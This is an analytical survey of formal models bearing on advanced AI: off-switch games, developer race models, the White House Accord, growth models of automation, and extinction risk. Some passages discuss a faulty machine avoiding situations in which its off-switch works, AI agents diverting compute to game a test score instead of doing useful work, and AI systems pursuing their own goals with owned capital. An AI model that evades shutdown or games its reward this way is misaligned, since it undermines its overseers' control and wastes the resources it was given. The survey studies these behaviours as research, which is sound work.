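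None of this protects people from a machine whose beliefs are badly wrong, which is when they most need the switch. Carey recommends looking for shutdown methods that rest on fewer assumptions, such as that one small, verified piece of code is correct. In his game, if the machine is hard-coded to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys, which gives an average payoff of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can avoid the situations in which the switch works, the expected loss returns, so designers also have to check for ways around the switch.

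## Models of a race to build advanced AI

Race models involve several developers who each want to build advanced AI first, unlike the off-switch game, in which one human and one machine have the same goal. Researchers use race models to work out how much risk the developers will take to win. Several models that appeared in 2026 support conflicting advice.

### A race with a single move

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that later researchers usually start from. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

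A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI itself, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 in a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters more than risk-taking, since a team can add at most one point to its score by giving up all its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se, so the benefit is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs ε/n. The two balance when

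s = μ/(en),

so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1). If everyone knows all the capabilities, the winner chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. (Safety cannot exceed 1 in either case.) With two teams, the probability of disaster is then:

| | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
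|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams have no information about capabilities. In the first row, if a team without information cuts its safety by 0.1, it gains five percentage points in its chance of winning but loses as much through extra disasters in races it would have won anyway. Teams that know all the capabilities can tell when a race is close. A leader that is only 0.3 ahead then has to cut its safety to 0.3, because otherwise the other team could overtake it and still have some chance of building a safe AI.

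Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity, merging teams and favouring technical approaches in which risk-taking gains little. They also suggest that teams keep their private knowledge secret when enmity or the importance of capability is high, though they admit that secrecy can hinder trust. Merging teams can also raise the risk. With e = 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 72 to 56 per cent if μ is 1, but raises it from 1.3 to 3.0 per cent if μ is 5. Only teams with low capability take risks in this version, and the best of two teams is more likely to have low capability than the best of five.

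The model holds the number of teams and their capabilities constant during the race, and gives every pair of teams the same enmity. Time is absent, so teams cannot watch each other and respond. Regulators and any AI built after the first are also absent. Armstrong and colleagues mention refinements such as partial information but think the simple model is enough for useful insights, so they in effect treat the difference these refinements would make as negligible for that purpose. They also thought the no-information case was close to reality in 2013, when developers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. This claim about the model's domain may no longer be true.

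### Watching a rival and responding

Secrecy looks much worse when developers can react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed of development at any time, within a range from 0 to 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g < 1. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which disasters occur, and a disaster permanently ends their profits. A firm's profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's progress at rate β.

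Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and the hazard is constant. Profits grow at a rate of 1 if both firms race, and at 0.5 without any risk if both keep level with safety research. Joint racing therefore has the higher payoff when the hazard is below 0.5. Either firm can secure at least that payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, so the firms cannot keep to the slower pace. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping level with safety research can both be equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Above 1, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

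Calling the risk in the first case "low" is misleading. At a hazard of 0.3, the chance of disaster in one unit of time is 26 per cent, and firms that race forever are certain to have one eventually. They race anyway because they discount distant profits and would lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. When firms start level with each other and with safety research, and discount the future heavily enough, perpetual racing is the only equilibrium outcome.

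Companies often have internal models that are more advanced than the ones they have released. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* therefore includes a version in which new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only after a delay. A firm can use the delay to build a lead in secret. With the numbers above (a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.7), pacing lasts only if the delay is below about 0.20 units of time. In that time, a racing firm's own progress would raise its profit by nearly half. At a hazard of 0.9, the limit rises to about 0.61 units, because a secret lead is worth less when a disaster is more likely to end it. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from revealing internal progress early, for instance to outside evaluators who work inside the company.

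This result is consistent with the earlier one because the two models involve different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn who is ahead, which nobody can change, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn whether a rival has sped up and can speed up in response. An evaluator who reports on a company's internal AI systems would reveal both, so a government cannot predict the effect of such reports from either model alone.

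Learning quickly what a rival is doing can also do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and that only developing new technology is dangerous, not using what already exists. Both firms stop by a definite point if each sees at once when the other stops, but they may never stop if the news travels slowly. The firms may also suspect each other of being unable to stop, and if they trust each other very little, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make an early stop less likely, because a firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first. Still faster detection makes an early stop possible again.

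### Does restraint reduce the risk?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has an assumed 15 per cent risk of losing control of the AI, while pausing is slower but completely safe. They measure the harm from losing control, C, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. A disaster can be many times worse than the victory of a hated rival in this model, whereas in the 2013 model it is never worse.

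A state does better to pause, if its rival pauses, when

C ≥ W(1 − exp(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1,

and does better to pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ sW(exp(B) − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1.

Here s is the safety of racing (0.85), W is the winner's advantage, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. B is (1 − s)/σ, where a larger σ makes the outcome depend less on who is ahead.

Two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 both race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between these thresholds, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. Doubling σ lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2. With σ back at 0.1 and C = 2, if one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, the leader pauses and the other state races.

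The first threshold for evenly matched states also depends on the assumed risk of 15 per cent, and rises from 1.6 to 2.9 if the risk is 5 per cent. More seriously, a pause in this model doesn't delay anything the states value. If both pause, one of them is still certain to win the benefits of superintelligence, without risk. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it. A real moratorium could postpone the benefits for years, which would raise the thresholds.

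Roussel and colleagues also cite open letters, opinion polls and government summits since 2023 as evidence that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. These show that people are worried, but C is the harm from a disaster relative to the value of winning. If states now value winning more as well, C may not have risen.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the size of a catastrophe has no effect on the race. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do every kind of mental work. The first to deploy it pays I and receives its value V with probability π. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D. If the second player gets no share of V, the payoffs are:

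- first player: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- second player: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe harms both players equally, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying first with following. Each wants to deploy first whenever πV is greater than I. Suppose π = 0.8, I = 10, V = 50 and D = 200. Deploying first yields −10 and following yields −40, so both players rush to deploy, although each would get 0 if nobody did. Tan calls this the "suicide region".

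The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy equally dangerous AGI. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players can still decide whether to start racing, and a high enough cost of disaster makes mutual restraint stable. Tan thinks this option is gone once a race is under way. But in the example, a player who believed the other would hold back would prefer 0 to −10.

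Tan also predicts that smaller disasters would not slow the race. This is right if such disasters only make people expect a worse catastrophe. If a disaster instead convinced both players that π was 0.1, πV would fall to 5, less than the investment of 10, and neither would deploy.

One of Tan's remedies is to make whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for 2D, which is 400 in the example, though Tan admits that nobody could post collateral on the scale of a global catastrophe. The other is to share the prize. In the example, the second player would need about 44 per cent of it.

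| Model | Players and choices | Crucial assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Several teams choose their safety once | Teams cannot react to each other | Knowing more about capabilities increases the risk |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Two firms keep adjusting their speed | Firms see each other's progress, perhaps after a delay | Pacing can last if the hazard is high enough, and at moderate hazards only if delays are short |
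| *Racing to Ruin* | Two firms decide when to stop for good | Firms cannot restart | Slow news or low trust can lead to endless racing |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states race or pause, once | Pausing lowers the risk and forgoes no benefits | A high enough cost of disaster makes pausing rational |
| Tan | Two players decide when to deploy | The rival would deploy equally dangerous AGI | The size of the disaster does not deter anyone |

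Changing one condition can reverse the advice, as with the polluting monopoly. A government choosing between Tan's advice and that of Roussel and colleagues has to know whether its own restraint would make a disaster less likely or only change who causes it, but both models assume the answer.

### People playing a race in the laboratory

These models also assume that developers calculate their best response to the risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave in a simple race. Participants played in pairs for at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately.

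Unsafe choices increased the player's own risk of a setback, which could happen only if they won or tied the race. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions: that people would take fewer risks when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction, as unsafe choices were about as common at a maximum risk of 90 per cent as at 60 per cent (t = −0.01), and a separate test of attitudes to risk did not predict who made them.

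After seeing that their predictions had failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. The findings from this search are therefore exploratory and need confirmation in a new experiment. The clearest is that the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round (p = 0.002).

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048). The effect was smaller and not significant in an analysis that did not account for first-round choices (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect reversed, and being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices.

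The paper suggests that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, not only on individual risk. But its experiment varied only the risk and kept competition the same in every treatment, so it cannot show what would happen if competition weakened.

A short game can still suggest a possibility worth investigating, such as that developers respond more to a rival's last move than to estimates of risk. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in firms or states, which decide over years, through boards or ministries, and with far more at stake. The players also endangered only themselves, whereas a disaster in the theoretical models harms everyone. The experiment therefore doesn't test Tan's prediction that shared ruin cancels out. A test would need a game in which each player's Unsafe choices put both players at risk.

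### A race model applied to the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

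Two months later, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) used a race model to assess the Accord. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The larger the share, the sooner a lab builds AI that surpasses human scientists, but the less time it has to learn how to make that AI safe. Building it earlier also improves the lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

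A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if this reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + k(N − 1)w.

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, and k, the strength of the contest, is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds. The prize's share of what the labs stand to gain is w. With three labs, r = 0.25 per cent, k = 7.5 per cent and w = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent. A rule that set the same research share for all the labs, in their joint interest, would have a hurdle of only r, or 0.25 per cent, because the industry as a whole bears the entire hazard and one lab's gain in the contest is another's loss.

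| Situation | Computing power spent on research | Months to the final stage | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One lab cuts its research to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | Not reported | 57% |
| All race, with five times as much computing power for safety | 75% | Not reported | 54% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
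| Common rule without that limit | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, even if Congress turns its four layers into law, because each lab could still choose its own speed. In the model, the race would slow if a common rule limited every lab's research, or if all labs published their findings about capabilities at once.

The conclusion about the Accord follows from how Gan models it, before any calculation. Audits in the model can increase safety work or make it more productive, but an auditor's report never leads a board to postpone a training run. If real audits did that, they would slow development. Gan says the model does not measure how well the oversight works. Even on Gan's figures, audits that raised the share of computing power labs use for safety from 5 to 25 per cent would reduce the risk by 21 percentage points, although the labs would race faster.

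Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge to go slower would fail. This depends on each lab setting its research share once for the whole period. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where firms can react to each other, the threat of a renewed race can keep both firms to a slower pace without any law. Gan accepts that such strategies could change the results.

The case for a common rule depends on labs learning about safety as time passes. Without that learning, delay would only prolong the danger, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. The size of the benefit depends on the assumed 75 per cent risk at full speed, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If that risk is 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

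Gan chose the value of k to make racing labs spend 50 per cent of their computing power on research, so the model does not test whether competition has that effect. No value of k produces 50 per cent if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but argues that the risk at full speed should be higher than these general estimates.

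The extreme rule of 0.06 per cent also reflects the choice to count only the labs' joint interest. Ignoring what customers would lose if better AI came four years later favours a slower pace, while ignoring what the public would lose in a catastrophe favours a faster one. The best rule for society could therefore be above or below 0.06 per cent.

The share of the danger that comes from the contest for the prize is also hard to determine, because it depends on what else has been fixed first. If the prize went to a lab at random, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, closing 91 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule. But if each lab first had to count the whole hazard from its own research, the risk would fall to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards would close only 39 per cent of the original gap. Because the two problems multiply each other, a government that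 fixed either one would achieve a large part of the benefit of fixing both.

The recommendation to publish everything depends on the strongest assumptions. If every finding reaches all the labs immediately, no lab can get ahead, and each lab's research affects how dangerous the shared technology is. Gan points out that real labs publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also treats catastrophe as a loss of control at one of the labs. It omits the possibility that somebody else could use the published findings to do harm, which is an obvious reason not to publish them.

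## Growth models of advanced AI

In the race models, the modeller chooses the size of the prize for building advanced AI. Economists use growth models to estimate how such a technology would affect an economy's output, wages and tax revenue. A well-known calculation from 2024 puts the productivity gain below 1 per cent over ten years, while other models predict growth that keeps accelerating. Both results follow from fairly standard assumptions.

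### A small share times a modest saving

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025; first circulated in 2024) treats the economy as a collection of tasks, some of which AI makes cheaper. A version of Hulten's theorem then implies that the gain in total productivity is roughly the affected tasks' share of the economy multiplied by their average cost saving.

Acemoglu took both figures from earlier studies. AI could affect tasks worth about 19.9 per cent of the economy, and firms would find it profitable to use in about 23 per cent of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent. Experiments suggested that AI saves about 27 per cent of labour costs. Since labour is only a little over half the cost of these tasks, the total saving is about 14.4 per cent. The productivity gain over ten years is therefore

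0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent.

This is about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowered the estimate further, to 0.53 per cent, because the experiments had covered tasks that are easy to learn.

The theorem is exact only for very small changes, but the error here is small. The output gain from a larger change depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input replaces another when their relative prices change. If tasks have an elasticity of 0.5, so that cheap ones are poor replacements for expensive ones, the exact gain is 0.69 per cent instead of 0.66.

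The estimate depends much more on the 4.6 per cent. According to the notes to the podcast *Will AI transform economic growth?*, the economist Anton Korinek considers it a reasonable description of AI in 2024. A government can't use it to predict the effects of systems that do most kinds of work, because the multiplication starts from the assumption that AI does few of them.

### When machines can replace workers

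Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review that they revised in September 2025, start from the opposite assumption, that AI can do essentially all work. They describe output Y with the production function

Y = (a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ)^(1/ρ).

K is capital, L is labour, and A and B measure how productive each is. The weight a lies between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is ε = 1/(1 − ρ). The two are gross substitutes if ε is above 1 and gross complements if it is below 1.

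Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of capital and labour, with A = B = 1 and a = 0.5. Its capital then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Labour's share of income | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times as high | 99% | 3.9 times as high |
| 1 | 10 times | 50% | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 9% | 5.5 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 times | 1% | Unchanged |

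In the first row, output can never double, however many machines the economy builds, because there are too few people to work with them. In the last row, a machine can do anything a worker can, including build more machines. Capital then grows by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 10 per cent a year, if the economy reinvests 30 per cent of output, each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. Doubling the machines' productivity raises capital growth to 25 per cent a year. Steady technical progress therefore makes the growth rate rise over time.

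Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the elasticity is at most one today. They conclude that if AI raised it far enough above one, growth would increase greatly and labour's share of income would fall towards zero. That share could fall even if wages rose, as the third row shows.

They also argue that full automation will come eventually if it is possible at any fixed cost, because rising wages will make it profitable. But this can take a long time. If a machine that replaces a worker costs $1 million a year and the worker earns $50,000, wages growing at 2 per cent a year take about 150 years to catch up. Anyone who expects full automation soon has to argue that the cost of machines will fall quickly.

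### From a few tasks to all of them

The two conclusions are compatible, because they concern different shares of the economy's tasks. Suppose that tasks have an elasticity of 0.5, that people initially do all of them, and that AI makes a share s of them completely free. If the workers it displaces all move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

1/(1 − s)².

With Acemoglu's share of 4.6 per cent of tasks automated, output rises by only 10 per cent, even though AI now does those tasks at no cost. Output quadruples if half of all tasks are automated, rises a hundredfold at 90 per cent, and grows without limit as the share s approaches one. The last few tasks matter more than all the others, and for them a forecast of cost savings is of little use without a forecast of which tasks people will still do.

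*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, gets both small and large effects from a single task model by changing its inputs. In its modest scenario, AI raises GDP in 2030 by 1.6 per cent, slightly more than Acemoglu's estimate. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is then 32 per cent higher and growing at 15 per cent a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios.

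Even in the extreme scenario, people still do the physical work. The model excludes rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so no setting produces explosive growth. Its small estimate of what faster research adds by 2030 is therefore probably a lower bound, as the paper acknowledges.

It also matters whether growth depends on the tasks left to people. Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which an economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Once AI can do everything and computing power is plentiful, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary jobs. A country could go on employing priests and footballers, for example, while computing power drove its growth. Their wages would depend on what it costs to reproduce their work by computer, and labour's share of income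 would still go to zero.

### Land, research and data

Automating all labour leaves natural resources as a possible limit. Trammell and Korinek call the fixed resource land and assume that it always earns the same share of income. Growth in the long run is then

technical progress / land's share.

Under full automation, with technical progress of 1 per cent a year and a land share of 5 per cent of income, growth is 20 per cent a year. If land's share were 20 per cent, growth would be 5 per cent. Today, labour is also in limited supply and capital earns about 33 per cent of income, so the same progress gives growth of only 1.5 per cent.

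Land's constant share of income is an assumption about a future economy in which labour is no longer scarce. If resources and machines are gross complements, land's share rises towards 100 per cent and growth eventually slows to the rate that improvements in resource use allow. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is distant, since resources now earn less than 5 per cent of income and people use less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the earth. But they add in a note that the share has probably stayed low only because people kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently. So today's low share isn't enough to conclude that growth of 20 per cent could last.

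AI might instead automate research and leave production to people. Let λ measure how strongly more research effort speeds up progress, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In an influential estimate, λ/β is about one third. At that value, automating research alone raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, which is not explosive growth.

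If AI automates both, growth accelerates without limit when

λ/β > 1 − α,

where α is capital's share in production. With λ/β at one third, α has to exceed two thirds. Today's share of about one third is too low, but a share of 95 per cent after automation is well above the threshold. For computer chips alone, λ/β may be about 5, in which case automated research could cause explosive growth without automated production. That figure assumes that chip designers gained nothing from progress in other industries, and that chips are all that research needs.

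Research may also need data that only economic activity can generate. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that accumulating either data or capital alone gives finite growth, while accumulating both gives unbounded growth because each makes the other more useful. This result assumes that all tasks are alike and that data from one task doesn't help with another.

### A bottleneck in software

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI writes code well and every stage of the work leaves a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier.

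Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They recorded 180 per cent more commits (bundles of related changes). But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases (finished versions that people can install).

The paper attributes this to the human work that remains at later stages, such as reviewing code. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. If the two inputs have equal weight and human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent, and an infinite amount of code raises it by 26 per cent.

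In four large app marketplaces, new apps attracted no more total use in their first three months than before, although the number of new apps had risen in most of these marketplaces. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Drawing on earlier research, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) explains that statistics can also lag because firms first have to reorganise, and national accounts largely miss that investment.

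These findings are good evidence against forecasting a whole industry's gain directly from the gain on one task. They are much weaker evidence against Trammell and Korinek's result, which concerns an economy where AI also reviews and releases the code. Demirer and colleagues say that future effects depend on whether AI takes over later stages or writes code that needs less review. Autocomplete alone increased releases by 10 per cent, so more of the gains from later tools have already reached finished software. To judge how close an industry is to full automation, economists should therefore check whether AI is beginning to do the work at the stage where it piles up.

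### Assumptions that go without saying

Economists usually know when they disagree about substitution. Jan Kulveit is more worried about assumptions they never mention. In his post *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), he argues that economic modelling of a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mostly "irrelevant or actively misleading", because it takes for granted several facts about today's world that AGI could change.

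One such assumption is that only people consume. An AI system that owned capital and had goals might spend money pursuing them, which would probably count as consumption. Another is that people have fairly stable preferences that serve their own interests. Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable machines to a five-year-old whose parents can change what the child wants, often just by explaining or showing something new.

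Models also assume that property rights are secure. Ownership is often recorded only as a row in a database, and it ultimately depends on a state that can and will enforce it. If power shifts to those who control AI, or to AI systems themselves, that record may give owners little protection. In Musgrave's terms these are all domain assumptions, though few authors state them as limits on where their models apply.

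Kulveit's treatment of comparative advantage shows how such an assumption can change a practical conclusion. The theory remains true when AI systems can be copied, but it no longer implies that people can live on their wages. Economists often reassure workers that even someone worse at everything can earn a living, because a more capable producer has limited time and will leave some jobs to others. The owner of an AI system, however, can start another copy. If a copy does an hour's human work for one cent, nobody will pay a person more than a cent for it.

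He also calculates that if an analysis ignores ten considerations that could each reverse its result, and has a 60 per cent chance of being right about each, its chance of being right about all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent. This assumes the ten are independent. The conclusion is more likely to be correct than that, because two reversals cancel out. If each error reversed a yes-or-no answer, the answer would be right about half the time, though only by luck. That is still useless to a government, so his practical point holds.

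### The same output under a different owner

In the comments, one reader agreed that economists can easily write down rigorous but misguided models, and asked which conclusions fail. The reader doubted that the predictions of explosive GDP growth and a falling labour share depend on whether some consumers are AI systems or whether AI influences people's preferences. Kulveit replied that he hadn't wanted to dissect individual papers. He linked to analyses of two of them and repeated that their central assumptions were implicit and unlikely. He did not explain how AI consumers would change a prediction about output.

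Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, provide a way to test the reader's claim. They use the simplest model of a fully automated economy, in which output is proportional to capital, and change only who owns the capital. People own all of it in one version, while in the other an AI system owns it and spends part of the output on goals that do not benefit people. They also assume that governments cannot tax this spending.

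For example, suppose the economy starts the year with 100 units of capital and ends it with 125, including what is left of the original 100. People or AI, whichever owns the capital, reinvest 96 per cent and spend the rest. (This is the best choice for an owner who values each year's spending by its logarithm and discounts the next year by 4 per cent.)

| | People own the capital | AI owns it, no tax | AI owns it, 4% tax on capital |
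|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| AI's own spending | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Human consumption | 5 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Left for next year | 120 | 120 | 115.2 |
| Growth | 20% | 20% | 15.2% |

The reader is right about output, which grows at the same rate in the first two columns. The prediction about output therefore doesn't need human consumers, but it does depend on the AI being as patient as people. If the AI reinvested only 80 per cent, the economy would have 100 units again the next year and would not grow. Insecure property could have a similar effect, since owners who expect to lose their capital have little reason to add to it.

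Labour's share of income is zero in every column, because nobody works. This too holds whoever owns the AI, as long as economists count AI as capital. If AI systems owned themselves, statisticians might count their earnings as labour income, and only *human* labour's share would fall to zero.

The conclusion about welfare no longer holds. People consume 5 units in the first column's economy and nothing in the second's, although GDP and its growth are the same in both. A finance minister who saw only the growth forecast could not tell which economy it described.

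The tax advice also changes. While people are the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing human consumption rather than relying on taxes on the computers and robots that businesses use, because those taxes discourage investment. Once AI owns the capital and does the spending, a tax on human consumption raises nothing in this example, because people have no other income. A tax on the AI's capital becomes the main source of revenue. The best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4 per cent here, so a more patient society would take less now and let the capital grow.

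That rate also depends on the logarithm, which makes the AI spend the same share of its resources whatever the tax. If people were less willing to exchange consumption now for consumption later, the best rate could be about 11 per cent with the same growth and discounting. If governments could tax the AI's spending, that would be the better policy, as it was for people. The advice therefore changes because the AI's spending cannot be taxed, and a change of ownership alone would not change it. The model also assumes that a government can collect taxes from an AI that owns the whole economy, and Kulveit wants economists to defend this kind of assumption about power.

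### Agents that work for themselves

AI systems can take resources from people without owning anything. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) subtracts from output the resources that AI agents use up for purposes nobody has checked. Measured GDP can then grow rapidly while the amount left for people shrinks. Suppose output starts at 100 and grows by 10 per cent a year, while this use starts at 10 and grows by 40 per cent. After seven years output is 195, but the agents use 105, leaving people with slightly less than the 90 they began with. If output grows faster than the agents' use, human consumption can rise a great deal.

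Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether market prices would keep such diversion in check. Each firm in the model gives computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent values the firm's profit, but it also values a score that the owner doesn't care about, such as passing a test without solving the problem. It diverts capacity, b, until a further unit adds as much to its score as it takes away from expected profit:

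m × (marginal profit of useful work) = ψ/(b₀ + b).

Here m is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep after possible disasters, and ψ and b₀ describe the agent's preference for the score. With ψ = 10, b₀ = 1, m = 1 and a marginal profit of 2, the agent diverts 4 units.

Prices limit how much capacity agents divert. Diversion leaves firms with less use for workers, so wages fall, and cheaper labour makes the remaining useful computing more profitable. If this raises the marginal profit from 2 to 2.5, the agent diverts 3 units instead of 4.

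But Pinter also assumes that diversion makes a common disaster more likely. If there is a 20 per cent chance of losing half of all output, m falls to 0.9. The disaster does not affect the agent's score, so at a marginal profit of 2 the agent now diverts about 4.6 units, which raises the risk further. The same economy can therefore settle at either low diversion and high consumption or high diversion and low consumption, depending on what agents expect.

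In the version with one industry, firms can build too much AI capacity because each ignores how its investment adds to the common risk. A small joint reduction would then make people better off. With two industries, this result can reverse. In Pinter's example, more AI in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful work then becomes more rewarding for software agents, and total diversion falls. A small charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one industry and lowers it in the other, so a government would need to know how the industries are connected before imposing one. The reversal disappears if customers can easily replace software with devices.

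To gauge the size of these effects, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central answers imply little diversion and only one possible outcome, while their pessimistic answers imply much larger losses. Pinter calls this exercise exploratory and says that measuring AI agents' preferences would need careful statistical work. The answers are weak grounds for leaving the matter to markets, especially because they come from the kind of system whose motives are in question.

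Pinter's model still assumes that firms own their computers securely, and both it and Korinek and Lockwood's model assume that people's preferences stay fixed. Dropping the second assumption is harder than adding an AI consumer to a model, which takes one more equation. If AI can change what people want, a government that aims to satisfy their preferences must first decide whether to count the ones they had before the change or the ones they have after it.

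## Formal models of extinction risk from AI

Gan's model of labs and Pinter's model of firms assume that a catastrophe is possible and assign it a probability, so they can't help us decide whether advanced AI would cause one. Some researchers have therefore asked what a model would need in order to represent how AI might kill everyone. Others divide the question into steps, estimate a probability for each and multiply the estimates.

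### A law about extreme optimisation

Goodhart's law, from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider an extreme version, "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", the claim that almost every goal specification would lead to human extinction if an AI system pursued it far enough. A goal specification is whatever the designers give an AI system to define its aim.

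They take no position on whether the law is true, and they discuss only a "weak" version, about what happens when optimisation has no limit. Someone can accept this version and still believe that no real AI system will ever optimise hard enough to be dangerous. A policymaker would need a quantitative version that estimates how much optimisation is too much.

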